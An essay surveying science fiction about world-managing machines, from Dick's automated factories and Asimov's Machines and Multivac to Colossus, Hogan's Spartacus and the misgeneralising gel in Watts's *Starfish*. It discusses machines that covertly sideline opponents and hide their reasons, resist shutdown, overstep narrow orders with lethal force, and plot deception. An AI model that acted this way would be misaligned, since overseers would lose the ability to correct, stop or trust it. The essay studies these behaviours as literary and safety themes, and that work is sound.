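The survivors first have to get the network's attention. When O'Neill and two others smash a delivery, the truck unloads an identical one. When they put the cartons back on the truck, it dumps them on the road again. Then they drink some of the milk, spit it out in disgust and shout at the truck. It gives them a form with boxes for every likely defect, such as sour, rancid or contaminated. O'Neill has them ignore the boxes and write that the milk is "thoroughly pizzled", a word he has made up. The factory can test for any defect it has on record, but this one isn't there, so it has to send a representative to ask about it.

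O'Neill tells the representative that "pizzled" describes something made when nobody needs it any more. It answers that its analysis shows a need for milk and no other source. He says that people would rather go without. This contradicts its instructions, which list milk as essential to the human diet. In effect, O'Neill is trying to change the goal, but the machine treats everything he says as information about milk. When he finally asks it to shut down, it states the condition for doing so and turns to leave.

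The others lose their tempers and beat the machine to pieces. A repair team collects the parts, and an identical representative tells them that the damage is bad for people because raw materials are dangerously short. This gives O'Neill the idea that two factories short of the same metal might fight over it, though factories normally ignore each other's vehicles.

The settlers work out from their unfilled orders that the Detroit and Pittsburgh factories have both run out of tungsten. They strip it from cutting tools, electrical switches and surgical instruments and pile it at a spot equally far from both factories. Pittsburgh's machines arrive first and start carting it away, and Detroit's machines ram them. Within hours both sides are bringing up guns and allies, and the Kansas City factory tells its customers it has suspended all shipments until further notice.

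The plan works, but it ruins the people who thought of it. More than a year later, the settlements live on ragged crops and horse-drawn transport, and the settlers find little they can use in the wreckage of the factory. They now grow their own wheat and make their own coarse clothes, so there is finally some outside production, but no factory representative has come to count it.

O'Neill and Morrison find one sealed level still working at the bottom of the bombed factory. It fires small capsules out of a hidden nozzle in the hillside instead of making goods or weapons. One capsule that has split open contains machines smaller than ants, which are building a miniature copy of the factory. Morrison guesses that the capsules are landing all over the Earth, and O'Neill wonders whether some might leave the planet.

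### Does the network want to live?

Much of what the network does looks like self-preservation. It replaces broken machines, puts up a better fence after O'Neill shorts out the old one, seals off compartments so that some repair units will survive, and finally scatters its seeds. When a factory delays calling in a cart under an enemy missile, one settler says the factory is afraid, much as Goethe's apprentice read feelings into a broom. But survival could be purely an instrumental goal, since a network whose only goal was to deliver milk would need the same repairs, fences and spare factories.

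The war is harder to explain in this way, because the network needs tungsten to supply people but stops all deliveries to fight for it. A planner who understood the purpose of the order would probably have noticed the contradiction. But the representative has said that it can't think in concepts and can only rearrange the information it has, and Dick describes the fighting factories as being in the grip of inflexible directives. The war therefore doesn't have to mean that the network has developed a purpose of its own.

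The shutdown condition, like the offer of a successor to the smoke machine, could have shown whether the network wants to survive for its own sake. But the survivors never produce enough to meet the condition, so no one learns whether the network would shut down. The seeds don't settle the question either. If they reached other worlds, that would look like reproduction for its own sake, because a factory on an uninhabited planet would have no customers. But O'Neill is only guessing that they do, and the nozzle fires in random directions, which requires no desire to go anywhere.

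Published responses differ on this point. Nick Joy, who reviewed the television version for Sci-Fi Bulletin, thinks the machines do nothing wrong except follow their programming blindly, and he holds people responsible for everything. TV Tropes, a fan-written wiki, also says the machines expand because expansion serves their task, but adds that the fight over resources pushed them to adapt for war and survival until they could reproduce. On this reading, competition produced something like a drive to survive, as it did in Marshall's imaginary machines, where the lines best at finding fuel outlasted the rest. The order of events fits this reading, since the seeds appear only after the war. Neither source argues its case at length.

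The television adaptation, written by Travis Beacham for the series *Electric Dreams*, takes place twenty years after the war. It gives the factory a human-looking representative, played by Janelle Monáe, and, as Joy notes, adds a theme of what it means to be alive. The ending is entirely different from Dick's. The settlers discover that they are artificial people, made by the factory after the real population died out because it needed customers. This takes the network's commitment to continued production further than Dick does, since his factories ignore what their customers want but don't manufacture the customers.

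### The machines that go back to work

"But Who Can Replace a Man?" (1958), by the English writer Brian Aldiss, begins as a machine called a field-minder finishes ploughing a field of two thousand acres. Aldiss's Earth has been ruined more slowly than Dick's. People became too numerous and exhausted the soil to feed themselves, and for hundreds of years a shrinking population has been dying of poor diet. War has added to the damage, and bomb craters and erosion have turned thousands of square miles into desert. The field-minder has orders to plant potatoes in the land it has just ploughed, although that land ought to rest.

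Each machine in this story gets specific instructions rather than a broad order to restore the land or protect people. Some, like the one that unlocks the warehouses, need new instructions every morning. Together, these bounded tasks have helped to wear out the planet. A ploughing machine that stops at the end of the field is safe only if the person who sends it out again the next day knows how much ploughing the soil can take.

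One morning the machines receive no orders. Their brains are graded from class one, the best, to class ten, and the weaker the brain, the more literally the machine answers questions. The unlocker, a class six, knows only that it has no orders. A small clerical machine of class three reasons that the radio still works and that another machine would have replaced any that failed, so the fault must lie with the men, whom nothing can replace. The machines then learn that all the men are dead.

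The cleverer machines respond by trying to seize power. A class-two radio operator declares itself leader because it has the best brain, and proposes to go to a city and rule it. The clerical machine announces that they are free. They crush the unlocker for following them without instructions, and they abandon other machines that break down or get stuck. In the city a class-one brain is already fighting the class twos for control, so the group turns south into the desert. The clerical machine says it would be better if people never came back. These machines talk about independence more openly than the humanoids or the factories in the other two stories, and unlike them, they seem to want something for themselves.

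Then they learn that a few people are still alive in the mountains. A digging machine says that men are more dangerous than machines and that it is lucky to have nuclear explosives. The party finds one man by a stream, almost naked and starving. He asks them for food, and they answer, "Yes, Master. Immediately!"

The machines abandon all their plans at the first order. Aldiss doesn't explain whether they never had goals of their own and were only acting in the absence of orders, or had goals that a human order overrode, and it makes no difference to the man. A dying stranger takes control of them with a single request, while Sledge, who designed the humanoids and spent decades trying to stop them, never managed to change anything they did.

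The machines' obedience may not save the man. The soil is exhausted, and they have crushed the machine that could unlock the store of seed potatoes. They have never had trouble obeying orders, yet the people who gave those orders have nearly starved to death. The story ends before anyone finds him anything to eat.

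## Computers that govern the world and its ecology, 1950 to 1979

Williamson's humanoids guard people one at a time, and Dick's factories deliver goods to people who still run their own settlements. From 1950, writers also gave machines the work of a government, such as deciding how much steel the world should make or whom the police should arrest. Isaac Asimov returned to this idea for decades, and his stories about it end in very different ways.

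Three Laws govern Asimov's robots. A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the First Law. It must protect its own existence unless that conflicts with the First or Second Law.

### Four small errors

"The Evitable Conflict" (1950), the last story in Asimov's *I, Robot*, takes place in 2052. Four giant computers, called the Machines, plan the economies of the Earth's four regions, which have 3.3 billion people in all. Nobody has to follow their advice, but almost everyone does because it works. Unemployment, shortages and famine have disappeared.

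People gave the Machines control of the economy because they feared a ruin that had not yet happened. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, explains this with a theory of history. He argues that Europe's conflicts over dynasties, religion and colonies all seemed inevitable, but war settled none of them, and they faded when society changed. The twentieth century's conflict over economic systems might have faded too, but atomic war might have killed people before it did. Robots and space travel arrived in time to make that conflict pointless, and the Machines are meant to prevent the next one.

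Now the Machines seem to be making mistakes. Waste in the Eastern Region is still tiny, but it has risen up to a hundredfold, from about a thousandth of one per cent of production to almost a tenth of one per cent. Byerley visits all four regions and then consults Susan Calvin, an expert on robot behaviour who is nearly seventy.

| What went wrong | Who lost by it |
|---|---|
| World Steel made 20,000 long tons too much | Its directors, who are losing their grip on the industry |
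| A cave-in put the Mexican Canal two months behind | Francisco Villafranca, the engineer in charge, who resigned |
| Mercury production fell at Almadén in Spain | Consolidated Cinnabar, which is selling the mines |
| A new iodine plant drove an older one out of business | Rama Vrasayana, who ran the older one and now has a lesser job |

Byerley first asks whether the Machines are faulty. The research director of the company that built them says they correct themselves, and that no human could check them. Mathematicians designed a brain, used it to design a more complicated one, and repeated this for ten steps. When Byerley showed a Machine its mistake about steel and asked what had happened, it replied, "The matter admits of no explanation."

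False data seem just as unlikely, because to go undetected they would have to fit all of a Machine's other data. If someone entered an average July temperature of 57 degrees Fahrenheit for Iowa, the Machine would return no answer.

Byerley therefore concludes that people are getting the right answers from the Machines and ignoring them. Villafranca, Vrasayana, five directors of World Steel and at least one man at Consolidated Cinnabar belong to the Society for Humanity, an association of powerful men who dislike taking instructions from computers. Byerley thinks they are sabotaging the economy to discredit the Machines. He wants to outlaw the Society, dismiss its members from responsible posts and make applicants for those posts swear that they don't belong to it.

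Calvin tells Byerley that disobeying a Machine doesn't work, because the Machine learns to allow for it. If a factory manager always makes a tenth more steel than the Machine tells him to, it will tell him to make 100 tons when it wants 110. So if World Steel has made too much, the Machine must have wanted it to.

### From a human being to humanity

Calvin explains why a Machine would want this. It works for everyone, so its version of the First Law forbids it to harm humanity or, by doing nothing, let humanity suffer harm. Economic disruption harms humanity more than anything else, and the most likely cause of disruption is the destruction of the Machines. The Machines therefore put their own preservation first, and are quietly moving people who threaten them into jobs where those people can do no damage.

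Self-preservation normally comes last in the Three Laws, so a person can order a robot to destroy itself. But once humanity depends on the Machines, preserving them falls under the First Law and outranks any order to stop. As with the smoke machine and its off switch, the Machines don't need to fear death to protect themselves.

Changing "a human being" to "humanity" also allows a Machine to hurt people, though Calvin says it may do so only minimally and only to save a greater number. But even the original law requires hard judgements about individuals, and a Machine has to make similar ones about the whole species. In a 2026 Deseret News essay on the story, the bioethicist Wendell Wallach asks how a robot could tell whether someone holding a knife over a fallen soldier is an enemy or a medic.

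The canal shows what "minimally" might mean. Villafranca insisted that the Machine had given him a different answer before the cave-in, but nobody believed him. If Calvin is right, Villafranca was probably telling the truth. The Machine would have given him figures that left out the effect of heavy rain, then given the investigators the correct ones. An official recalls that nobody died, but Asimov doesn't explain how the Machine could have been sure that nobody would be standing under the slope. In the film *I, Robot* (2004), a computer with much rougher methods reasons in a similar way.

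### Calvin's case for machine rule

When Byerley protests that humanity has lost its say in its own future, Calvin answers that it never had one. The weather, the fortunes of war and economic forces that nobody understood had always determined what happened to people. The Machines do understand those forces, so if they stopped governing, people's lives would again depend on chance and on whoever was strongest at the time.

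The Machines also have a very good record. They have prevented wars that could have killed everyone, while damaging a few executives' careers. Nobody has gone hungry because of them, and Vrasayana still works as an engineer. Byerley's plan to ban an organisation and require oaths would have treated the Machines' opponents more harshly than the Machines do.

People have not become idle either, unlike those in Forster's underground rooms. In the Tropic Region they have wiped out the tsetse fly and the malaria mosquito, watered deserts and built a new capital. The official in charge there regards his Machine as a labour-saving device that the region could manage without. People still have to think of new questions and discover new facts for the Machines to work on. A cotton buyer, for instance, can grade a bale by feeling a tuft of it, but he can't explain how, so there is no data to give a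 Machine.

Machines are also less corruptible than politicians. In "Evidence", the previous story in the book, Calvin says that the Laws would make a robot in government incapable of tyranny, corruption or prejudice, and that it would leave office after a decent term.

Finally, she argues that people don't know what is good for them in the long run. They might be happiest in a farming society with a smaller population, or in one enormous city, or with no government at all. The Machines have far more information for working this out. People would fight the change because they are attached to what they know, so the Machines should preferably make it without telling them.

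### Nobody can check

Byerley objects that Calvin doesn't really know any of this. She admits that she is guessing, though from a lifetime's experience with robots.

If something had instead gone wrong in the sixth of the ten design steps, and the Machines now cared only about staying in power, Byerley would find the same things as he would if Calvin were right. There would be small errors in production, opponents losing their jobs, and a computer that refused to explain itself. He can't ask an engineer to look inside the Machines, because no engineer understands them. Calvin takes the refusal to explain as kindness, because the truth would hurt people's pride, but a Machine with something to hide would refuse too.

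People can still check some results, such as hunger, unemployment and war. A good record on these is a reason to trust the Machines, but only as long as the Machines want what people would recognise as good. If they decided that the Earth needed fewer people, they would count a falling population as a success. By Calvin's account, they would try to keep the reason secret, and they would treat anyone who tried to stop them as they treated the Society for Humanity.

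Byerley calls this horrible, and Calvin replies that it may be wonderful. She believes that Byerley was a robot, though he had his body destroyed at his death and left no proof. If she is right, a robot is appalled by the Machines' rule while a human welcomes it. According to Deseret News, Asimov leaves readers to decide who is right. But he gives Calvin the last word in the argument, and at the end of the book she says robots stand "between mankind and destruction".

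### The computer that wants to die

Asimov gave a computer even more responsibility in *All the Troubles of the World*, which appeared in *Super-Science Fiction* in April 1958, according to An SF and Fantasy Bibliography. The computer, Multivac, fills Washington and has branches in every town. It directs the economy and keeps a file on each of the four billion people on Earth. At eighteen, people have to tell it their most secret thoughts and deeds. It uses this information to predict crimes so that officers can arrive before anyone commits them. In return, anyone may go into a booth and ask Multivac for help with a personal problem.

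Multivac's workload keeps growing because it is so successful. People learn that they can't get away with serious crimes and stop planning them, which leaves Multivac free to predict lesser ones, such as wife-beating. Bernard Gulliman, the politician in charge of crime prevention for the year, wants it to predict disease as well, which he expects to help his career. He orders an analysis of whether Multivac has the capacity for this. Multivac carries out the analysis itself, and the result is favourable.

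Then Multivac reports a plan to destroy Multivac. It names Joseph Manners, a mild man in Baltimore who has no idea what he is supposed to have done, and puts the probability at 12.3 per cent. The officials watch him and then confine him to his house, and the figure rises to 17.3 per cent. After they arrest him, it reaches 22.4 per cent.

The officials' precautions are part of Multivac's plan, because the arrest makes Manners's sixteen-year-old son, Ben, go to a booth and ask how to help his father. The officials overlooked Ben because the warning they read was about his father's file, and children have no files of their own. Multivac tells Ben how to get past the guards in Washington and which lever to pull when a light turns red. Two men grab him just before he pulls it. Pulling the lever would have burned out enough circuits to need a month of repairs. Multivac had picked the family because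 Ben looks like a messenger who works in the building.

Ali Othman, an official who has spent most of his career with Multivac, thinks it has become a living thing and is tired of carrying everyone's troubles. To test this, he asks what it wants more than anything else, and it answers on a card, "I want to die."

This is a clear case of a machine with wants of its own. If Multivac cared only about its work, it would protect itself, since Gulliman expects even a short breakdown to bring down the government and the economy. Othman's explanation is that Multivac is tired, but the card gives no reason. Its mandate still forces it to report the danger to itself and to record the instructions it gave Ben, which is how the officials find him. Othman expects it to learn to lie with practice, and eventually to succeed in getting itself destroyed.

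Calvin's Machines were dangerous because no one could make them leave, whereas Multivac wants to leave people who depend on it completely. Campbell's machine also left the people who depended on it, but for their benefit. Multivac's plan ignores what would happen to anyone else, although it does keep its promise to Ben, whose father goes free.

### Robot birds and the meaning of "human"

Asimov's "—That Thou Art Mindful of Him" (1974), later collected in *The Complete Robot*, changes the history of the Machines from his 1950 story. Keith Harriman, the research director of U.S. Robots, recalls that they solved "the ecological problems that had threatened human society" and then phased themselves out. They had decided that people were coming to use them as a crutch and that this was a form of harm, so the First Law required them to go. In the earlier story, their great achievements were peace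 and prosperity, and Calvin expected them to rule forever.

Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962) and the report *The Limits to Growth* (1972) came out between the two stories, but Asimov mentions neither in his note on the later story and doesn't explain there why he made the crisis ecological. The Machines' departure supports Calvin's trust in them, but people had no more control over it than over the Machines' rule, and Harriman thinks it only strengthened the public's fear of robots.

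By Harriman's time, about two centuries after U.S. Robots was founded, robots are banned from Earth and the government has given the company two years before closing it. Harriman sees that the Second Law is part of the difficulty. Robots in space take orders from experts, but on Earth they would also get orders from children, criminals and well-meaning people who don't know what they are asking for. He has designed robots that learn to weigh people's orders by qualities such as intelligence, maturity and social responsibility, but opponents reply that a robot has no right to rank one person above another. Harriman gives the problem to his newest robot, George Ten, which asks permission to discuss it with its predecessor, George Nine.

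The two robots suggest that the company start with robots nobody will fear. Wikipedia's *That Thou art Mindful of Him* describes the new products as simple electronic birds and insects that monitor and correct ecological problems. The first is a bird that controls pests. A bird that can only catch a certain kind of fly takes no orders, so it needs neither the Three Laws nor a way to judge who deserves obedience. The public can get used to robots by seeing them do useful work, and the company survives.

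Each bird has a narrow job, but the programme has no stopping point. If robots replaced enough of the animals that keep pests down, farmers could not remove the robots without losing their crops. Writing Atlas' *That Thou Art Mindful of Him* describes the plan as a trick to make people gradually replace parts of the ecology with robots until robots dominate every other form of life.

Harriman doesn't know about this part of the plan. At the end of the story, the two Georges discuss in storage what a human being is. They have learned to judge people by mind and character and to disregard outward form. One asks the other which thinking being it has met is the best by this measure, and the other names the one who asked. They conclude that they are human beings, and better ones than those made of flesh, so the Three Laws oblige robots to protect and obey the Georges first. Then they wait for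 people to stop fearing robots.

The Georges count themselves as human beings, so the people who wrote "A robot must obey human beings" now come second, though no robot has broken a law. The Machines of 1950 had interpreted "a human being" to mean everyone, which at least left everyone under their protection.

Harriman could have prevented this without giving up his idea. He wanted robots to decide which human beings were worth obeying, which required them to compare people's minds. But he let them use the same comparison to decide who counted as human. If he had given them a fixed definition of a human, such as "anyone born to human parents", a robot could still have preferred an engineer's order to a burglar's, but it could never have ranked itself above them both.

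The reviewer at Asimov Reviews considers this story Asimov's most thorough treatment of an idea he also used in *The Naked Sun* and *Foundation and Earth*, but doesn't much like it, perhaps because the ending seems vaguely hostile to robots. Asimov classed it as "clearly a Robot-as-Menace story". As a teenager he had read so many stories of that kind that he couldn't stand them.

### Rebuilding a world for nobody

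In Roger Zelazny's *For a Breath I Tarry* (1966), humans are extinct and machines have been maintaining the Earth for thousands of years. People had put a computer called Solcom into orbit and given it the power to rebuild the world after a war. They had also buried a second computer, Divcom, deep underground to take over if Solcom was damaged. A stray atomic missile hit Solcom and Divcom started up, but Solcom repaired itself.

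Both have claimed to be in charge ever since. Divcom says that any damage to Solcom puts Divcom in control, while Solcom says the order meant only damage that couldn't be repaired. Nobody is alive to say which reading is right. They agree that the Earth needs rebuilding, so each builds cities and bridges and knocks down the other's. After blowing up one of Solcom's bridges, Divcom's side complains that the bridge should have been a quarter of a mile downriver.

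Frost, a machine that Solcom built, runs the northern hemisphere from the North Pole. A solar flare disturbed Solcom while it was making him, and he came out different from the other machines. Multivac had too much to do, but Frost's duties take only a few hours a day. He feels a need to work at full capacity all the time and has no orders about the remaining hours, so he takes up Man as a hobby.

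Frost starts by digging up bathtubs and buttons. Then Mordel, a small machine that works for Divcom, offers him all the surviving books. In return, Frost agrees to serve Divcom for ever if he concludes that he can't become a man. He reads everything, builds himself eyes and ears like a person's, and goes to see a sunset, which strikes him as a sunrise in reverse. He tries sculpture and carves a plain cube as a portrait of himself. Eventually he grows human bodies from the cells of seventeen people he has found frozen in the ice, and prepares to transfer his mind into one of the bodies.

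Solcom forbids it because it would disrupt the plan for the Earth. Frost asks what the plan is for, and Solcom can only answer that Man ordered it and that no one may question Man's orders. Frost says that people wanted the Earth rebuilt so that they could live on it, and asks, "What good is a house with no one to live in it?"

Solcom has followed the literal wording of the order for millennia, and the result is empty cities. Frost considers what the people who gave the order wanted. His reading also justifies something he already wants to do for other reasons, but it is still a good reading, and following it would have prevented the building of many useless bridges.

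In his first five minutes as a man, the light, noise and smells overwhelm him, and he manages to say only that he is afraid. Back in his old circuits, he announces that he has failed and that nothing matters. Beta, the machine in charge of the southern hemisphere, asks whether anything but a man can feel despair.

An old ore-crushing machine then provides better evidence. Long ago it killed the last man on Earth because it could not stop its hammer in time, and Solcom condemned it to carry his bones and tell the story to every machine it met. The machines had to listen because the bones gave its words the authority of a man's. When Frost tells it to go away and crush ore, it puts down the bones and goes.

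If Frost is a man, the others have to obey him, but they must also protect his life and keep it in his body. He begs them not to put him back, but they do, because they rank protection above obedience, as the humanoids did when they overruled Sledge. This time it turns out well. Six months later Frost has learned to walk and talk. He gives Solcom and Divcom a hemisphere each, tells them to stop demolishing each other's work, and then invites Beta to come and have a body made for her.

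The new order has no end point either, since the two computers are to go on building and maintaining the Earth. But they can now ask Frost what the order means. Frost settles their ages-old argument about the word "damage" in a few sentences.

### Missiles and a ridge on the Moon

The British writer D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966) begins with a much narrower handover. The American government puts a computer in charge of its nuclear missiles so that nobody can start a war out of anger or panic. Its designer, Charles Forbin, has sealed it inside a mountain where no one can interfere with it. This makes sense for a deterrent, because if Americans could switch the computer off, Soviet agents might be able to as well. Sledge protected the humanoids' directive for a similar reason, and he too was then unable to stop what he had built.

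Colossus soon discovers a Soviet computer called Guardian and demands a connection to it. When the two governments cut the connection, the computers launch missiles to force them to restore it. Once reconnected, the computers act as one and can use the missiles to back any demand, including constant surveillance of Forbin.

In Joseph Sargent's film version, *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), technicians secretly try to disarm the missiles during routine maintenance. Colossus lets them continue for a while, then detonates warheads in their silos. It announces that it was built to prevent war and has done so. It says it will now deal with famine, overpopulation and disease, and that people can choose between "the peace of plenty and content or the peace of unburied death".

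This is overfulfilment on a large scale. A computer can hold off an immediate attack by controlling missiles, but to prevent war for good it has to control everyone who might start one. Hungry countries might go to war over food, so it has to control farming too. Calvin's Machines reason in much the same way about threats to themselves, but they ruin a man's career where Colossus kills him, though Colossus is more open about being in charge.

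*The Two Faces of Tomorrow* (1979), by the British-born writer James P. Hogan, is about people who try to find out what a computer will do before they give it control of the Earth. A computer network already helps to run the world and its bases on the Moon. A construction team on the Moon asks it to clear away a ridge, which would be slow work with ordinary digging machines. The network smashes the ridge with a mass driver, an electromagnetic launcher for throwing lunar rock into space, and nearly kills the people working nearby.

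The network had a very limited task, removing one ridge, which would end once the ridge was gone. But the order didn't restrict how the network could do it. Nobody had thought to tell it not to bombard people, because a human crew wouldn't have needed telling.

Raymond Dyer is working on computers with more common sense, which should avoid this kind of accident. But a cleverer system might also be harder to switch off, so he and his colleagues design a test. They put an advanced program called Spartacus in charge of a space station, well away from the network on Earth, and give it an instinct to survive. A team backed by soldiers then tries to shut it down, using stronger measures each time Spartacus gets around the last ones.

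They fail because Spartacus learns to protect its power supply and builds machines to fight for it. People die, and the survivors lose control of the station. The fighting ends only when Spartacus realizes that its attackers are thinking beings who want to live, as it does, and stops treating them as a threat.

It makes sense to test a machine that resists as hard as it can, because if the team could switch that one off, they could probably switch off a milder one. But Dyer's team gave Spartacus its survival instinct, so their failure to switch it off doesn't show whether a computer without that instinct would fight back. It does show that they shouldn't count on the off switch. The people on the station are saved by a conclusion that Spartacus reaches on its own, which nobody could have predicted.

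## Terraformers, guardians and clean-up robots, 1999 to 2008

In Peter Watts's *Starfish* (1999), governments and companies let a computer make a decision about all life on the planet because computers of its kind have a good record. They don't test it first, whereas Hogan's engineers tested theirs on a space station before they would trust it with the Earth. Watts's computer also learns from examples instead of following written rules like Sledge's directive for the humanoids or Asimov's Three Laws, so nobody can look up its goals.

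Writers of this period also worried about kinds of ruin other than war, which did most of the damage in the stories of the 1940s and 1950s. In *Starfish* the trouble starts with a shortage of electricity, in the film *I, Robot* (2004) pollution is one of a computer's complaints about people, and in *WALL-E* (2008) rubbish has buried the cities. Climate change stays in the background. Watts describes millions of refugees penned in along the Pacific coast, and a submarine pilot who expects the region to burn down long before it floods.

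### A decision for a "disinterested party"

The power stations in *Starfish* stand on volcanic vents three kilometres down in the Pacific, and their crews have been surgically altered to work in the water without air tanks. A microbe called ßehemoth also lives at the vents. It survives from a separate line of life that lost out to ours billions of years ago, and it absorbs nutrients far more efficiently than ordinary microbes. Cold salt water has kept it at the vents, but human blood is warm and much less salty, so a crew member could carry it ashore. There it would slowly starve the organisms that keep soil fertile, and then everything that depends on them.

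People's demand for power brought them to ßehemoth, which they did not create, and construction equipment has probably already carried some of it to land. The authorities have secretly burned down a shipyard and part of a suburb to contain it. Patricia Rowan, an executive of the Grid Authority, has locked up Yves Scanlon, a psychologist who visited one of the stations it runs. She tells him that the chance of disaster if he went free is perhaps one in a thousand, or one in ten thousand, and that this is still too high.

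Mexico might lose its western coast if the burning continues. It can't afford to do the job itself and won't let its northern neighbours do it, since that would give them an advantage in trade. The other powers don't trust each other either, so they look for a party with no interests of its own. They choose a smart gel, a computer made of cultured brain cells that its users call a "head cheese". They pick one at random from the internet so that nobody can claim a rival has prepared it. Every member of the consortium helps to train it, and they then authorise it to act without asking them.

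The gel starts by having a second gel installed near the vents, next to a buried nuclear bomb. The bomb is meant to sterilise the area, but it could also set off a huge earthquake along the coast. The second gel therefore simulates the explosion repeatedly, at about fifteen minutes a run, and waits for a moment when the damage on land would be small enough. This is a sensible and fairly limited use of a computer, and the danger comes instead from the first gel.

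### Checkers or chess

Scanlon asks to interview the gel. It tells him that it has no feelings or preferences and tends to repeat whatever its training has reinforced. He gets it to agree to call this behaviour "good", and then asks whether it would feel better playing chess or checkers. It has never played chess and has to look it up, but it picks checkers "without hesitation". Scanlon thanks it and ends the conversation.

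Watts then describes the gel's history from its own point of view. The gel, whose network address is Node 1211, used to protect the internet from viruses. Files are simple strings of data that stay the same, while viruses are complicated strings that copy themselves and mutate. After sorting a great many files and viruses, 1211 arrived at a general rule, "Simpler Is Better", except that something can be too simple to count as a system.

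1211's new job supplies it with data about two systems, labelled "biosphere" and "ßehemoth", and a list of signals it can send. The labels mean nothing to it. In its simulations the two systems can't coexist, so it concludes it has to choose between them. The biosphere looks bloated to it, with trillions of redundant parts. 1211 sides with ßehemoth, which is simpler and displaces the biosphere in about 71 per cent of the simulations.

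| Choice | A gel that had learned to protect what people value | A gel that had learned to prefer simple systems |
|---|---|---|
| File or virus | File | File |
| Checkers or chess | No reason to prefer either | Checkers |
| Biosphere or ßehemoth | Biosphere | ßehemoth |

The first row largely explains why nobody noticed. On the internet, the simple thing was always what people wanted to keep, so a gel with the wrong goal did exactly the same work as a gel with the right one. A news report early in the novel credits the gels with cutting infections by 15 per cent in six months. That record was evidence that gels could tell files from viruses, but not of which of the two goals they had learned.

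The people in charge make this worse. The technicians who trained the gel complain afterwards that nobody told them what was at stake. Rowan is reassured by its request for a second gel, which she takes as a sign of family feeling. She also assumes that anyone who wants to know how the gel reasons can ask it. Scanlon warns her that it may have learned which sounds to make in reply to other sounds without understanding any of them. Its answers are a patchwork of other people's phrases. Kirkus Reviews stresses that nobody at the Grid Authority understands the gel.

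Scanlon does understand it after the question about checkers, but he says nothing. Rowan's organisation has used him and will probably let him die, and he has come to identify with the vent crews, whom his silence might save for a while.

### How well this matches goal misgeneralisation

The story fits the definition closely. Like the CoinRun agents, the gel stays skilful in a new situation where its aim is wrong. A merely confused gel would have done much less damage. This one runs competent simulations and finds a way around its own training. The training still compels it to blow up the vents, but it can try to move a living sample of ßehemoth elsewhere first.

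A scheduling program accordingly offers a pilot eight and a half times his normal pay to collect the crew of the infected station in the middle of the night. Only one of them, Lenie Clarke, comes aboard. Another gel flies the aircraft and has orders from the network to drop Clarke in the sea fifteen kilometres from the coast. Rowan had decided to let the crew die in the explosion, so the gel treats them better than she does, though to 1211 they are only a means of transport.

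The Ansible review *Peter Watts* calls the gels in *Starfish* hard to believe, because their flaw seems to belong to an older kind of science fiction in which someone forgot to define "injure" in the First Law. The plots are similar in that people discover too late what their machine has been doing. But a better definition would have fixed the law, while the gel learned from examples and had no written rule to correct. Its trainers would have needed different examples, such as a valuable program that was complicated or a virus that was simple. They could also have tested it with a quick question about checkers.

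The gel applies a rule about strings of computer code, unchanged, to a choice between a microbe and the living world. A leap that large is harder to defend, and none of the real cases Thorstad mentions comes close to it. Watts did have real research in mind, however. His notes to the novel cite Masuo Aizawa, a Japanese scientist who had joined a few nerve cells into something like a logic gate, and work at Carnegie Mellon University on neural networks that steer vehicles over rough ground.

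The novel also shows, more sharply than the earlier stories, that a machine can take a side without having feelings or wants. A court acquits a man who destroyed a gel in a museum, because gels can't suffer and have no desire to survive. The defence's argument is sound as far as the reader can tell. Rowan's consortium reasons in much the same way when it assumes that a machine without feelings must be neutral, but 1211 favours one side despite having no fear, ambition or resentment.

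### The cost of stopping it

Rowan's people replay Scanlon's interview until they see the problem, and satellites then show that a shuttle that should be in dock is over the vents. Unlike Sledge, they can still stop their machines. An ordinary computer, "a stupid one this time", sends the code that sets off the bomb, and the gel beside it either can't resist or doesn't try.

Using the override is itself a catastrophe. The planners had thought there was an even chance of sterilising the vents without damage on land, provided the gel could wait for the right moment, but the override removes that wait. The explosion sets off a great earthquake, and a thirty-metre wave kills some five million refugees on the coast. A missile then brings down the aircraft carrying Clarke. She survives, infected, and starts swimming towards the mainland.

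In the sequel, *Maelstrom* (2001), she has come ashore and the authorities burn whatever she may have contaminated. BingeBooks' page on *Maelstrom* includes a scene in which a technician starts to explain the fault to Rowan in terms of the training algorithm, and Rowan puts it more plainly. They taught the gels to protect data, she says, and the gels somehow "generalized" this into a preference for simple systems. Shah, Varma and colleagues gave a similar account of real systems two decades later. The technician adds that the idea of ßehemoth had been on the network for some time before it did any harm through that one gel, so destroying 1211 would not have solved the problem. SF Encyclopedia's *Watts, Peter* lists two more volumes, from 2004 and 2005, which are set after the attempt to contain ßehemoth has failed.

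### A planet that does not recognise its settlers

Karl Schroeder's *Ventus* (2000) belongs in this history, though it has no ruined Earth, because its machines manage a planet more completely than those in any of the other works. People sent the machines, known as the Winds, ahead to the lifeless planet Ventus to give it air, soil, water and wildlife. The Winds did so with nanotechnology, devices too small to see, which spread through everything on the planet.

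The Winds finished the work. But when the colonists arrived, the Winds didn't recognise them and destroyed their advanced technology, according to Reactor's *The interesting question of thalience* (2009). The colonists' descendants live among armies, queens and swords, and regard the Winds much as people in a fantasy novel regard spirits. The descendants divide nature into animals, plants and "mecha", the machinery that grows alongside both. FactorDaily describes the Winds as mostly benign, but they see the settlers as invaders and don't allow them to progress.

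The order was to make the planet habitable and then keep it habitable. The first task has an end, and the arrival of people who can breathe the air would be a good sign that it is done, but the second goes on indefinitely. Dick's factories have a condition for stopping but never let people meet it. On Ventus, the people the planet was prepared for do arrive, but the Winds consider them a disturbance to the environment they are supposed to protect.

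This is partly a failure to say who the planet was for. Harriman made a similar mistake with the two Georges, though they at least knew what people had meant by "human being". The Winds, by contrast, understand the planet in their own way, and the settlers' words, including those of the original order, may not match anything in that understanding.

Nobody on Ventus can overrule the Winds, because they destroy anything advanced enough to threaten them. Outsiders have more power but make poor rescuers. Humanity has just defeated a godlike artificial intelligence called 3340 elsewhere in the galaxy, and 3340's last agent, Armiger, has come to Ventus, hunted by two of the people who fought 3340. Armiger put a device in Jordan Mason, a young man from the planet, that gives him visions. According to Unglue.it's *Ventus*, Jordan is desperate enough for an explanation to risk waking the Winds. If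 anyone can learn how to talk to the Winds, the settlers may regain control of their planet, or a servant of 3340 may take it.

### Thalience

Schroeder calls the Winds' kind of independence "thalience". In the novel, an imaginary document called the Hamburg Manifesto defines it as "an attempt to give nature a voice without that voice being ours in disguise". According to the manifesto, this is the only way an artificial intelligence can have an identity truly independent of its creator's.

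FoAM's *Thalience* reproduces a longer explanation, which starts from the idea of automating science. A simple robot might stack blocks, knock them over and build its own model of what happens. Later robots could do more sophisticated experiments and make copies of themselves. If people left them alone long enough, the robots might describe the world accurately with concepts that no human scientist had used.

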